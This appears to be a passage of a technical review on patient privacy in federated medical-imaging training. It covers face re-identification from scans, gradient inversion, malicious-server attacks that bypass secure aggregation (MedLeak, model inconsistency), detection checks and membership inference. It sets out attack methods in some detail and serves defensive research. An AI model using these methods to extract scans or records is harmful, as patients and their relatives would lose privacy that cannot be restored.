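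Jwa and colleagues ran a simulation, using random numbers in place of faces, to estimate how much harder it is to match a scan to a person as the number of candidates grows. For scans with the face removed, accuracy fell from 9.6% with 157 candidates to 0.8% with 6,500, about the number of Black women aged 25 to 29 in the Pittsburgh area. With 865,000 candidates, it was 0.03%. If the attacker first filled in an average face, accuracy was 8.6% with 6,500 candidates and 0.6% with 865,000.

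People can be identified from head scans that keep the face intact, even when the search covers many more images. In *Re-identification of anonymised MRI head images with publicly available software* (2024), Steeg, Bohrer and colleagues scanned four members of their team who had photographs online. They uploaded faces reconstructed from the scans to a free website that searches more than 800 million images. It found two of the four, each in under ten minutes.

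For one of the two, the correct photograph was fourth among 71 results. The site also repeatedly suggested celebrities, so a stranger would have had to work out which result was right. Four volunteers with a known online presence are too few to give a success rate, but the test shows that the search needs no special skill.

To recognise a patient's face from a scan, an attacker needs most of the head in fairly fine detail. In *Reproducibility of Facial Information in Three-Dimensional Reconstructed Head Images*, a study of 60 head CTs, software compared faces built from thicker slices with faces built from 1 mm slices. It matched all 60 with 2 mm slices and 95% with 5 mm slices, but only 17% with 10 mm slices. Many medical networks train on separate slices, and one slice contains no recognisable face, so an attacker would have to recover many slices from one patient and put them in order.

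### Removing the face

Hospitals and researchers can delete the face from a scan before sharing it or training a network on it, a step called defacing. A network that has never seen a patient's face can't leak it directly, but an attacker may be able to guess the face from the rest of the head. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI*, trained diffusion models on 180 people and used them to rebuild the faces of 484 others from defaced scans. Measured by the distance between face surfaces, the rebuilt faces were closer to the real ones than an average face was. This measure does not show whether software would match a rebuilt face to the right person.

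Replacing the face in a scan withstood attack better than deleting it. In *Red Teaming mri_reface*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked 469 scans in which a program had replaced the patient's face with an artificial one. Their best attack produced realistic faces, but these were no closer to the patients' real faces than an average face was.

Neither method hides the brain. In *Simple Image Processing and Similarity Measures Can Link Data Samples across Databases*, Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026) removed the skull and face, aligned the brains to a standard template, evened out their brightness and compared each pair of scans using SSIM, a measure of image similarity. In an Alzheimer's study with two scans each from 227 people, SSIM separated same-person pairs from all others without error, even though the two scans came from different types of scanner and were up to nine years apart.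 The method needs no model training. They also used the correlation between brightness values, for which a good cut-off was about 0.97. A blurred reconstruction from model inversion would probably fall below that.

In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) report that in their earlier tests, brain features still matched 66–73% of people after defacing. In their newer work, they ran each scan through public networks and compared only the resulting lists of features, not the images. With the most revealing network, the closest list belonged to the same person for more than 90% of scans in a group of 150 people. An attacker can sometimes recover a similar list by dividing a network's last-layer gradients, as described in the previous section. The attacker may therefore not need to rebuild a scan to link it to a patient,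 although finding a match among 150 people is far easier than among a city's patients.

Linking two scans reveals a name only if one of them has a name attached. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, asked specialists to rate 34 types of brain data from 1 to 5. They classed only intact structural MRI and CT scans as identifiable. Defaced scans scored 4 for the chance of singling out a person among other records but 2 for the chance of identifying them, because few databases link brains to names.

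The ratings apply only to a brain and skull with no visible abnormality, not to a patient with an unusual tumour or a missing piece of bone. They also depend on attackers not having access to brain scans, and a breached hospital archive would contain both scans and names.

Defacing can also remove medically relevant parts of a scan. *Development of a defacing algorithm* (2025), a study of CT scans from patients with head and neck cancer, found that the area due for radiotherapy extended into the deleted region in 4.9% of patients, most of whom had tumours of the nose or sinuses. It recommends sharing head CTs, defaced or not, only under signed agreements that forbid facial recognition.

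### Records without images

A health record can identify a patient without an image, because a combination of ordinary facts can be unique. *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* cites an estimate that 15 demographic attributes can identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Pernet and colleagues point to an analysis in which demographic details were more identifying than clinical questionnaire scores. An attacker who recovers age, sex and postcode from an update may therefore learn who the patient is before recovering any medical information. Recordings of the brain's or heart's electrical activity can also be distinctive.

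### A lasting harm

A patient can't change a diagnosis the way a bank can replace a stolen card number or a user can change a leaked password. Old scans can also remain useful to an attacker because anatomy changes slowly, as shown by the X-rays that matched after twelve years. A scan can reveal more than its label, too. Ziller and colleagues give the example of a reconstructed image that shows a missing breast, from which an attacker can infer past breast cancer. Schwarz and colleagues note that a matched face could expose other information in a research database, including cognitive test scores, genetic data and family history.

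Genetic data and family history also concern relatives, who may never have agreed to take part. If someone has an inherited disease, their brothers and sisters may carry the same variant. Anatomy is partly shared too, and Sharma and colleagues cite a study in which brain scans of close relatives were more alike than those of unrelated people. Nobody in these studies identified a relative from a scan, so the clearer risk to families comes from the diagnosis or genetic result attached to the scan.

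## Does the attack work under real hospital training conditions?

An honest-but-curious server can reconstruct a patient's scan if a hospital sends it an update computed from a single image. In most tests closer to real training, where each batch contains several images or each update combines many training steps, the server recovers nothing recognisable. Nearly all of these tests are simulations, and many use everyday photographs and large modern networks, whereas medical teams often train small networks on scans reduced to a lower resolution.

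### Fixed or changing averages

Kaissis and colleagues (2021) used the gradient-matching search of Geiping and colleagues to rebuild chest X-rays from updates in a federated study. Hatamizadeh and colleagues objected that the sites in that study had trained with fixed batch normalisation, using averages that were set in advance and never updated. Developers seldom train modern networks this way.

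Changing averages make the search harder, and the server's errors in estimating them add up over several steps. The ResNet-18 tests by Valadi and colleagues support the objection, because one version of the network resisted the attack until the sites held their averages constant.

Some developers, however, keep the averages fixed. Valadi and colleagues note that this is usual when adapting RetinaNet and DETR, two networks that locate objects in pictures. Teams that train on two or three scans at a time also have reason to do this, because so few scans give poor estimates of the mean and variance.

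A site that updates its running averages can withhold them, and the attack by Hatamizadeh and colleagues failed without them. Valadi and colleagues found that a server could partly compensate by estimating the statistics from other images. On batches of 16 small photographs, this gave an SSIM of 0.040, compared with 0.030 for the older method that uses the site's own running averages. But they chose the best of several estimates by comparing the reconstructions with the original images, which a real attacker would not have.

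### Nine simulated hospitals

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested their attack, which imitates the changing averages, on nine simulated sites. The sites trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on everyday photographs, to distinguish normal chest X-rays from those of COVID-19 patients. Each site went through its images once per round for 100 rounds. The researchers recorded the updates with NVIDIA FLARE, a working federated learning system, and attacked each site separately. They repeated the experiment with colour photographs of the retina.

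Eight sites had between 8 and 512 images, half of them normal and half from COVID-19 patients. Four sites used a batch size of 4 and the other four used 8, so they took different numbers of training steps before sending an update.

| Images at the site | Steps per update, batches of 4 | Steps per update, batches of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 128 | 32 | 16 |
| 512 | 128 | 64 |

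The ninth site was a deliberate worst case, with one normal X-ray and one training step per update.

Only the ninth site leaked patient data. Its reconstruction was closer to the patient's scan than the average chest X-ray that the attack started from, which had an SSIM of 0.37. For the other eight sites, the reconstructions were on average less similar to the training images than the starting image was. A few scored above it, but the researchers compared them with the originals and found no identifiable detail.

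The researchers also measured whether a reconstruction could identify the image it came from. An image network trained on everyday photographs turned each reconstruction, and every image held by the nine sites, into a list of features. A reconstruction counted as a match if the most similar list came from the attacked site. The identifiability score is the number of distinct matches divided by the number of the site's training images. The ninth site scored 1.0, but it had only one image, so it could score only 0 or 1. The other sites scored below 0.1 with far less added noise than the ninth site needed for protection.

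The site with eight images and batches of eight sent its update after a single step, as the ninth site did, but it did not leak. This shows how much batch size alone matters. Yin and colleagues recovered photographs from larger batches, but mostly with known batch statistics and many categories, whereas these X-rays have only two labels.

In further tests on the ninth site's image, Hatamizadeh and colleagues added other X-rays, first by enlarging the batch and then by taking more steps with one image each. Both changes made the reconstruction worse. The extra steps worsened it partly because the server's estimates of the averages became less accurate.

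Reconstructions from round 90 looked more like real chest X-rays than those from round 10. But reconstructions from sites with several images did not match anyone in the training set.

The clearer reconstructions late in training seem to conflict with the finding by Guo and colleagues that better-trained networks leak less. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower leakage to the gradients of different images becoming more alike. Hatamizadeh and colleagues instead suggest that a trained network has learned better features, and that unusual images still cause large errors late in training. The tests also differed, as Guo and colleagues attacked everyday photographs with the older search method, while Hatamizadeh and colleagues attacked an X-ray network that had learned from photographs before the first round. When they started from an untrained network, the reconstructed images were less recognisable.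 How the stage of training affects leakage from a hospital model is therefore unsettled.

### How much noise hid the single X-ray

The researchers also had each site add random noise to its update before sending it. They set the noise's standard deviation by multiplying the 95th percentile of the update's absolute values by a chosen number. If that percentile is 0.0004, for example, a multiplier of 25 gives a standard deviation of 0.01.

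As the noise increased, the reconstructions of the ninth site's X-ray moved back towards the average chest X-ray. In round 90, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the SSIM to the 0.37 baseline. The identifiability score stayed at 1.0 up to a noise multiplier of about 20, and in most rounds the attack still beat the baseline up to about 25.

At those settings, the noise was more than 20 times larger than nearly every value in the update. The attack could still recover the image, probably because the noise is independent for each of the network's roughly 11 million parameters, so a search that fits all of them at once averages much of it out. The model also became less accurate as the noise increased, so a site with very little data would lose a lot of accuracy by using this method for protection.

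Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably exaggerated the risk. They point out that all nine simulated sites were more exposed than real hospitals, which have more images and use larger batches. Hospital A in the earlier example takes 188 steps per round, more than any of the simulated sites. But they tested only image classification with convolutional networks such as ResNet-18, and they did not test attacks that use an image generator, as the later GradInvDiff does.

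All of the study's authors worked at NVIDIA, which makes FLARE, and the company benefits if hospitals consider federated learning safe. They published their code, so other teams can check the result.

### Newer networks

In a study first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Valadi and colleagues tested five image networks newer than ResNet-18, which dates from 2015. They were responding to a Swedish healthcare pilot that lost its extension after a regulator raised the threat of gradient inversion. They used photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, with one image per batch and one training step, and gave the attacker the correct label.

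The researchers also chose a favourable target. They tried the attack on five photographs using Swin-T, the network that had leaked most in preliminary tests, and picked the one that the attack reconstructed best. They then ran the attack 30 times on each network, adjusting the attack's settings as they went.

| Network | Images in the batch | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|---|
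| Swin-T | 1 | 0.387 | Some coarse shapes and colours |
| Swin-T | 2 | 0.108 | Almost nothing but noise |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1 | 0.343 | Traces of the overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | 1 | 0.338 | Traces of the overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | 1 | 0.214 | Almost nothing but noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 0.017 | Almost nothing but noise |

A second photograph was enough to defeat the attack on the most vulnerable network. Ranking the networks by score alone would be misleading, because SwinV2-T scores within 0.05 of Swin-T but its reconstruction contains no recognisable object.

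SwinV2-T revises Swin-T, in part by moving normalisation from before each processing block to after it, a change similar to the difference between the two versions of ResNet-18. Valadi and colleagues do not attribute the result to this change alone, because SwinV2-T differs in other ways too. When they adapted its first layers to photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, the network leaked accurate copies of them. A medical team that shrinks its scans a great deal and adapts the network to them may make it more vulnerable.

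Guo and colleagues also found that network design can matter more than batch size. Their attack recovered less from ResNet-50 with a batch of one image than from the smaller ResNet-18 with a batch of 64.

Valadi and colleagues also attacked three networks that draw boxes around objects, as a hospital model might do for lung nodules. In ordinary training, the attack failed on all three (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR), even with one image per batch. With fixed averages, it recovered faint but visible structure from YOLOv8-nano and nothing from the other two.

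The researchers got the YOLOv8-nano result only when they stored numbers at twice the usual precision. The gradient mismatch differed by only about one part in ten billion between random noise and the true image, so at ordinary precision the attack returned a blank picture. A failed attack can therefore be due to the attacker's numerical precision rather than the model's safety.

### Why the search fails

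To find out whether a failure came from the gradient or from a poor search, Valadi and colleagues designed a test that needs less computation and does not run the attack.

1. Start from random noise and draw a straight path to the true image.
2. At points along the path, take a small step towards the true image and measure how much the gradient mismatch falls.
3. Take ten random steps of the same length from the same point.
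4. Record how often the best random step reduces the mismatch more than the step towards the true image.

A score near 0 means the mismatch points towards the true image, and a score near 1 means it gives the search no useful direction. The three object detectors scored 0.97, 0.88 and 0.91 in ordinary training. YOLOv8-nano with fixed averages, the only detector that leaked, scored 0.00.

A low score does not guarantee that an attack will work. Versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T adapted to small photographs scored 0.09 and 0.01, but the full attack could not recover an image from noise on either. Valadi and colleagues suggest that this is because many different images fit the gradient about equally well. On the 224 × 224 photographs, every network scored 0, including those on which the attack failed, so the test cannot explain the results in the table above.

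Valadi and colleagues also used only one target image per setting, and they chose it for its leakage through Swin-T, which may have made Swin-T look unusually vulnerable. They gave the attacker no learned prior, meaning knowledge about images taken from another trained network, and they state that their findings do not extend to attacks that use one. GradViT, an earlier attack of that kind by several members of Hatamizadeh's team, reconstructed 224 × 224 images from vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16 and Swin-T.

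They give a similar warning about medical imaging, where small convolutional networks, low resolution and normalisation before each convolution are common. All three resemble the set-ups in which their attack worked. The X-ray experiment of Hatamizadeh and colleagues is therefore the better guide for a hospital with such a model. In that experiment, combining several patients' images provided the protection.

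Five of the seven authors list Scaleout Systems, a Swedish federated learning company, as an employer, and three of them co-wrote the paper introducing FEDn, a federated learning program. They too have a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, although their warning about medical models limits how far a hospital could rely on that answer.

### More steps or more patients?

Guo and colleagues tested how taking several local training steps affects the attack, using photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. They compared a server that knew the site's training settings and could replay the steps, one that guessed the settings, and one that treated the whole update as a single gradient. The SSIM scores for batches of 16 were as follows.

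| What the server does | Site goes through its images once | Site goes through its images five times |
|---|---|---|
| Replays the training with the correct settings | 0.505 | 0.525 |
| Replays it with guessed settings | 0.397 | 0.349 |
| Treats the update as one gradient | 0.150 | 0.131 |

Guo and colleagues call even the best of these reconstructions unsatisfactory and conclude that ordinary local training resists the attack by itself. But in the top row, the extra passes give no added protection. That row is the relevant one for hospitals, because in practice the server often sets the training configuration, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues assume that the server can read it.

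The two studies are compatible if the number of different images matters more than the number of steps. Going through the same images five times adds steps but no new images. In the X-ray experiment, each extra step added a new image, and the reconstruction got worse. Repeated passes over a small clinic's 20 scans may therefore protect its patients less than one pass over 2,000 would.

Whether the attacker knows the labels also matters. When Huang and colleagues reconstructed 16 small photographs, the images were worse without the correct labels. If a batch of X-rays has only two labels, the server may not know how many patients have each. Valadi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the labels, so their failed attacks are stronger evidence of safety than if the attacker had not known them.

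### Reviews and dissenting results

Two reviews presented at USENIX Security 2025 also found the threat narrower than early demonstrations implied. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the "limited threats" that the attacks pose in practical systems. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion, according to Valadi and colleagues. They also find that newer attacks still rely on the original gradient matching and differ mainly in what the attacker is allowed to know or do. Guo and colleagues agree in their review, but their experiments used everyday photographs and celebrity faces, so they add little direct evidence about scans.

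Researchers are still developing new attacks. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same conference, describes an attack aimed at realistic federated settings. *Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues) reports finer reconstructions and an attack that is less affected by differences in the network's starting values. Even if today's attacks fail on an update, an attacker who stores it may succeed with a newer attack in five years.

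The clearest disagreement in medicine comes from *Federated generative prompt learning with vision foundation models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It presents Fed-GPL, in which hospitals train a small add-on to a large pretrained image model and leave most of the model unchanged. For diagnosis from retinal photographs and skin images, they train about 8% of the parameters. Lin and colleagues attacked both Fed-GPL and an ordinary federated ResNet-50. The reconstructions from ResNet-50 showed coarse structures and some features resembling the training images, while those from Fed-GPL were mostly noise.

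In the main experiments, each site had 400 images for diagnosis, used batches of 32 and went through its images twice per round, which makes about 25 steps per update. Recovering patients' images from updates like these would contradict the X-ray simulation, but recovering them from the gradient of a single image would not. The privacy analysis does not report the batch size or number of steps for the attacked updates, so it is unclear whether the two studies conflict.

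The analysis also includes no comparison with a guess made without the update. Without that comparison, coarse structure is weak evidence, because retinal photographs share a round outline and a bright disc where the optic nerve enters the eye.

The comparison network, a ResNet-50 that Lin and colleagues trained from scratch, is also a problem. On skin images it distinguished melanoma from harmless lesions no better than chance. If poorly trained networks leak more, as in the tests by Guo and colleagues, this one is a poor stand-in for a working hospital model. A leaky comparison also makes Fed-GPL look better, so its developers have the opposite interest to NVIDIA and Scaleout. The noisy result for Fed-GPL is still plausible, because when Guo and colleagues attacked sites that trained only a small add-on, they recovered low-resolution images but not higher-resolution ones.

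Other medical researchers treat the attack as a reason for extra protection. *Enabling End-to-End Secure Federated Learning in Biomedical Research on Heterogeneous Computing Environments* (2023), which presents the federated learning platform APPFLx, reports that training settings affect how well an attack works, but concludes that choosing them well does not remove the need for dedicated privacy protection. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025), which proposes a defence and tests it on several types of medical image, describes the attack as a way of stealing patient privacy. Defence developers need a successful attack to test against, so their experiments often start from conditions that favour the attacker and are a poor guide to how often those conditions occur in hospitals.

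### Conditions that change the risk

The table combines the results for an honest-but-curious server that sees one site's update. The conditions interact, so one favourable condition is not enough to make a site safe.

| Condition | Higher risk | Lower risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in a batch | One | Several; eight were enough in the X-ray test | Hatamizadeh and colleagues, Valadi and colleagues |
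| Training before each update | One step, or repeated passes over a few images | Many steps over different patients' images | Hatamizadeh and colleagues, Guo and colleagues |
| Batch normalisation | Fixed averages | Averages that change in training and stay at the site | Hatamizadeh and colleagues, Valadi and colleagues |
| Network | Small, or with normalisation before each convolution | Deeper, or a modern design used at its intended image size | Valadi and colleagues, Guo and colleagues |
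| Image size | 32 × 32 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels or more | Valadi and colleagues, Guo and colleagues |
| Labels | Known to the server, or different for every image | Unknown to the server and shared by many images | Guo and colleagues, Huang and colleagues |
| Server's information | Current global model and exact training settings | Either one missing | Hatamizadeh and colleagues, Guo and colleagues |
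| Stage of training | Late rounds in the X-ray test, but an untrained network in the photograph tests | Unsettled | Hatamizadeh and colleagues, Guo and colleagues |

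## What can a dishonest coordinating server recover?

In simulations, a server that alters the model to extract data has recovered hundreds of nearly perfect scans from one round of training. Large batches do not prevent this, and neither does secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the sites' updates. But a hospital that inspects the models it receives has a good chance of noticing the alteration.

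### Adding updates without reading them

Secure aggregation relies on random numbers that cancel out. Suppose training changes one parameter by +0.10 at hospital A and by −0.02 at hospital B. The hospitals agree on a random number r, say 7.31, and keep it from the server. Hospital A adds r and sends 7.41, while hospital B subtracts r and sends −7.33. The server can't work out either hospital's change from these numbers, but it can add them to get 0.08, the sum of the true changes. The hospitals do the same for every parameter, with a new random number each time.

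With more sites, each pair shares its own random numbers. In the original protocol, as *DisAgg* (2026) describes it, two sites agree on a key, use it to generate a mask as long as the update, and apply the mask with opposite signs. If a site drops out during a round, its partners' masks no longer cancel, so the remaining sites help the server remove them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) adds another mask to each update, which keeps the update hidden even if the server can reconstruct the shared masks.

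Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, describe two benefits of secure aggregation when the server is honest but curious. Adding many updates together blurs what each patient contributed, and a server that still recovers something can't tell which hospital it came from. In the X-ray simulation by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, for example, the server would have seen the update from the one site that leaked only as part of a sum with the other eight.

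Two hospitals get less protection than a larger group because either one can work out the sum of their updates from the new global model and subtract its own to get the other's.

### Getting around the sum

Secure aggregation protects the summing of updates, but each site computes its update from whatever model the server sends. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious server can exploit this by sending the target hospital a normal model and every other hospital a model altered so that training produces an update of zero. In the example, hospital B would send 0 − 7.31 = −7.31. The server would add this to hospital A's 7.41 and get 0.10, hospital A's change alone.

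The masks cancel as intended, so neither stronger cryptography nor more hospitals would help. In a less conspicuous version of the attack, the server isolates only a few of the target's parameters, chosen to reveal whether the hospital's data have a particular property, such as containing a particular person's record.

After the server has isolated one hospital's update, large batches still protect the images, but the server can remove this protection by altering the network again. Exact recovery by division requires an image to be the only one in its batch to activate some neuron, which happens only by chance in an ordinary network. A malicious server can add a layer in front of the network that spreads the images over many neurons, so that most of them can be separated. Because this layer receives the scans themselves, the server can recover them by simple arithmetic instead of a long search.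 Images that the layer does not separate come out blended.

### MedLeak

In *MedLeak*, Shi, Haque and colleagues (2025) combined both alterations and tested them on medical data. They simulated five hospitals that used secure aggregation and took five training steps before sending an update. They counted an image as recovered if its SSIM was above 0.9 and its PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy, was above 20.

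| Images | Size in pixels | Recovered from 100 images | Recovered from 500 images | Time for 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from MedMNIST | 28 × 28 | 100% | 96% | 1.0 seconds |
| Chest X-rays from COVIDx CXR-4 | 224 × 224 | 95% | 81% | 9.8 seconds |
| Brain MRI | 224 × 224 | 96% | 80% | 8.8 seconds |

The reported SSIM was 0.99 in every test, even when recovery failed for a fifth of the images, so it was probably calculated only on the successful recoveries. By comparison, an honest-but-curious server in the simulation by Hatamizadeh and colleagues recovered nothing recognisable from a batch of eight X-rays.

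The attack worked as well with 25 hospitals as with five, and only slightly less well when each hospital went through its images nine times before sending an update. The size of the added layer mattered most. With 100 images, the recovery rate rose as Shi and colleagues increased the layer from 50 to 250 neurons. Since the server chooses the layer's size, a hospital cannot rely on its batch size for protection. Shi and colleagues suggest that hospitals could add many artificial images to crowd the layer, but this might make the model less accurate.

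The recovered images kept most of their medical content. A model trained to detect COVID-19 was correct on 91% of the recovered X-rays and 95% of the originals. Copies this accurate would also be much easier to link to a patient than the blurred images from gradient matching, and probably almost as easy to link as the original X-rays that Packhäuser and colleagues matched.

Shi and colleagues also attacked a model trained on medical abstracts, which they cut to 200 or 300 words. They counted a text as recovered if less than 5% of its words were wrong. The server recovered at least 94% of the texts in batches of 20 and about 76% in batches of 100, in 1.5 seconds or less. Counting only the recovered texts, the word error rate was at most 0.52%, or one or two wrong words in 300. The abstracts are an imperfect substitute for patient records. The example that Shi and colleagues print summarises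 research on 350 patients.

To set up the added layer, the attacker needs data similar to the hospital's. Shi and colleagues argue that such data is easy to get in medicine, because public collections are available and scans of the same body part look alike. But in their tests, the attacker's data came from the same collection as the target images and amounted to 10% of that collection's training set. A real attacker would probably have scans from other hospitals and machines, which would match the target's images less closely, so recovery rates would probably be somewhat lower.

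### Radiology reports and discharge summaries

*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on clinical text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words produced by a tokeniser. The researchers expected a tokeniser designed for radiology to make leakage worse. RadBERT's tokeniser keeps "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) as one token, while GPT-2's splits it into several, all of which the attacker would have to recover.

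Six simulated sites trained a small language model on discharge summaries, diagnostic reports and chest X-ray reports. The malicious server added a layer and tried to recover passages of 32 tokens. A typical report contains between 5 and 40 such passages. The table shows the share of passages from discharge summaries that the server recovered exactly.

| Tokeniser | 64 passages per batch | 128 passages | 256 passages |
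|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (general) | 64.7% | 46.4% | 27.3% |
| RadBERT (radiology) | 70.0% | 50.8% | 28.5% |
| LLaMA-2 (general) | 67.5% | 48.4% | 27.5% |

Batch size accounted for 94% of the variation in exact recovery. The tokeniser accounted for less than 1% and made no significant difference on any of the datasets. The added layer had 1,000 places for tokens, while a batch of 64 passages contains 2,048 tokens and a batch of 256 contains 8,192. In larger batches, more tokens share a place and blend together. The attack then tends to return common words, so rarer clinical terms are lost first.

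Larger batches gave only partial protection. Some rounds with 256 passages leaked about as much as rounds with 64, and an attacker could use a larger layer.

About 75% of the clinical terms in each dataset appeared somewhere in the recovered text. The researchers did not check which report each term came from, so this does not show that the server could connect a term to a patient. Most direct identifiers had already been removed from the public datasets, so the experiment could not measure how often names would leak.

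Parampottupadam and colleagues call their set-up a worst case because the server could change the model and see each site's update separately, while the sites neither checked the model nor added noise to their updates. They expect much lower recovery rates where hospitals check the model, use secure aggregation and add some noise. MedLeak shows that secure aggregation alone does not provide this protection if the server can send different models to different hospitals, so much depends on whether hospitals check the models.

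### What a hospital would have to inspect

Valadi and colleagues left malicious servers out of their study, partly because sites can detect the tampering. An added layer is the easiest change to find. In the radiology-report study, the added layer increased the number of parameters by about 193,000, or 1.4%, and a hospital that counted them would notice.

*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) points out that a deliberate check for added layers may not be necessary. In PyTorch and TensorFlow, the usual loading functions put the server's parameters into a network that the hospital has already defined. If the parameters include an extra layer, the software reports an error or ignores the layer. This doesn't protect a hospital that runs model code supplied by the server, because that code would build the extra layer too.

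Shi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid suspicion by tampering with the model in the first rounds, when its parameters are still random and changes to them are hard to recognise. This might hide altered parameters, but not an extra layer.

An attacker can also keep the network's structure and change only its parameters. Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) found in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that sites could detect every earlier malicious-server attack, and then designed one that passed the known checks.

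Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested that attack and three others that leave the structure unchanged. One of these lets the server describe in ordinary words which images it wants. The study, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, proposes that each site inspect three things:

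- **The parameters.** Before training, the site looks for neurons that are nearly copies of each other, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce.
- **The errors on its own images.** The site compares the new model with the one it trained in the previous round. A sudden jump in errors suggests tampering.
- **The gradients of its own images.** The site makes the same comparison for the size of each image's gradient. The attack by Garov and colleagues makes the gradients unusually small.

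To run these checks, a hospital needs to know the agreed network structure and keep a copy of its last model, but the other sites and the server do not have to change anything. The checks caught every attack in all 22 main set-ups, which had either 10 or 100 sites. In 19 of them, fewer than 1% of normal rounds triggered a false alarm. The rate reached 34% and 24% in two set-ups with 10 sites, but more cautious settings reduced it to about 4% and still caught nearly every attack. Over 200 rounds, a 4% rate means about eight false alarms per site, so hospitals would need a plan for handling them.

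On a data-centre graphics processor, the checks took about 12 seconds for ResNet-18 and 32 seconds for a small network with large fully connected layers. Checking errors and gradients takes longer at sites with more images.

Carletti and colleagues used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, so the false-alarm rate on scans is unknown. They also designed the checks with these four attacks in mind, and a future attacker could try to make an altered model behave more like the previous one.

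Wang and Li argue that an attack cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect. They say that the attack by Garov and colleagues depends on batch normalisation and on sites sending an update after a single training step, because further training overwrites the tampering. Hospitals usually take many steps before sending an update, which supports Wang and Li's argument. The dependence on batch normalisation is less reassuring, since medical teams still use it, as in the X-ray simulation with ResNet-18. Wang and Li also base their conclusion on published attacks, and attackers and defenders have been responding to each other since 2024.

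### What current software checks

According to Parampottupadam and colleagues, current federated learning software does not require sites to verify the model they receive. But NVIDIA FLARE, Intel OpenFL and Owkin Substra let a site run its own checks before training. A hospital could compare the model's structure and parameter count with an agreed specification and reject any model that differs.

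The parameters themselves are harder to verify because they change every round and hospitals have no reference copy. Hospitals can instead check that they all received the same model. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) proposes a protocol in which the server sends an authentication code with the model, and hospitals stop training if their codes differ.

This check stops the server from isolating one hospital's update, but the server can still send the same altered model to every hospital. That could let it recover scans from all of them, though not which hospital each scan came from. The hospitals would therefore still need to inspect the model.

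NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes another option, in which the server combines updates inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed to keep even its operator from reading or changing the code or data inside. Hospitals run only training code approved in advance. They then have to trust the hardware and whoever approves the code, but they rely less on the organisation running the server.

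## What can be learned from a finished medical model?

Someone with access to a finished diagnostic model can sometimes tell whether a particular patient's data was used to train it. Recovering that patient's scan from the model is much harder, although image generators trained on scans often reproduce them. Federated learning does not protect against these attacks, because they target the finished model.

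### Was this patient in the data?

Most earlier tests of membership inference reported one success rate for a whole dataset. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published in Nature in June, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) instead measured the risk to each patient in seven datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,000 chest X-rays | 65,000 | 14 chest conditions |
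| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 chest X-rays | 65,000 | 14 chest conditions |
| EMBED | 360,000 mammograms | 19,000 | Breast density |
| FairVision | 28,500 images of the retina | 28,500 | Eye diseases and their severity |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,500 skin images | Unknown | Benign, malignant or not a growth |
| PTB-XL | 21,800 ECGs | 18,900 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,000 emergency department records | 201,000 | Admission to hospital |

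For each dataset, they trained 200 small networks, each on the records of a randomly chosen half of the patients.

The attack works because a model usually assigns a slightly higher probability to the right diagnosis for records in its training data than for new ones. The attacker submits the patient's record once and compares the resulting probability with the results of reference models they have trained on similar data, with and without that record. If the probability better fits the models trained with the record, the attacker concludes that the patient was in the original training data.

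Knolle and colleagues calculated how well this works for one record by comparing the roughly 100 networks that had it with the roughly 100 that did not:

AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence in networks trained on the record, m₀ and s₀ are the same for the other networks, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Confidence is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right diagnosis. The AUC is the probability that a network trained on the record has higher confidence than one that wasn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

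Suppose the average confidence is 2 with the record and 1 without it, which correspond to probabilities of about 88% and 73%. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is 0.92. If the averages differ by only 0.1, the AUC is 0.56.

A patient's score is the highest among their records, because one recognised record is enough. Taking the highest score inflates the result a little. The random error on one record's score is about 0.04, so a woman with 18 mammograms who faces no real risk might score nearly 0.6, but this error could not produce a score near 1.

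Averaged over all records, the attack did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a small group of patients who were much more exposed, some almost perfectly identifiable as members of the training data. The researchers took standard precautions against overfitting, so careless training does not explain this.

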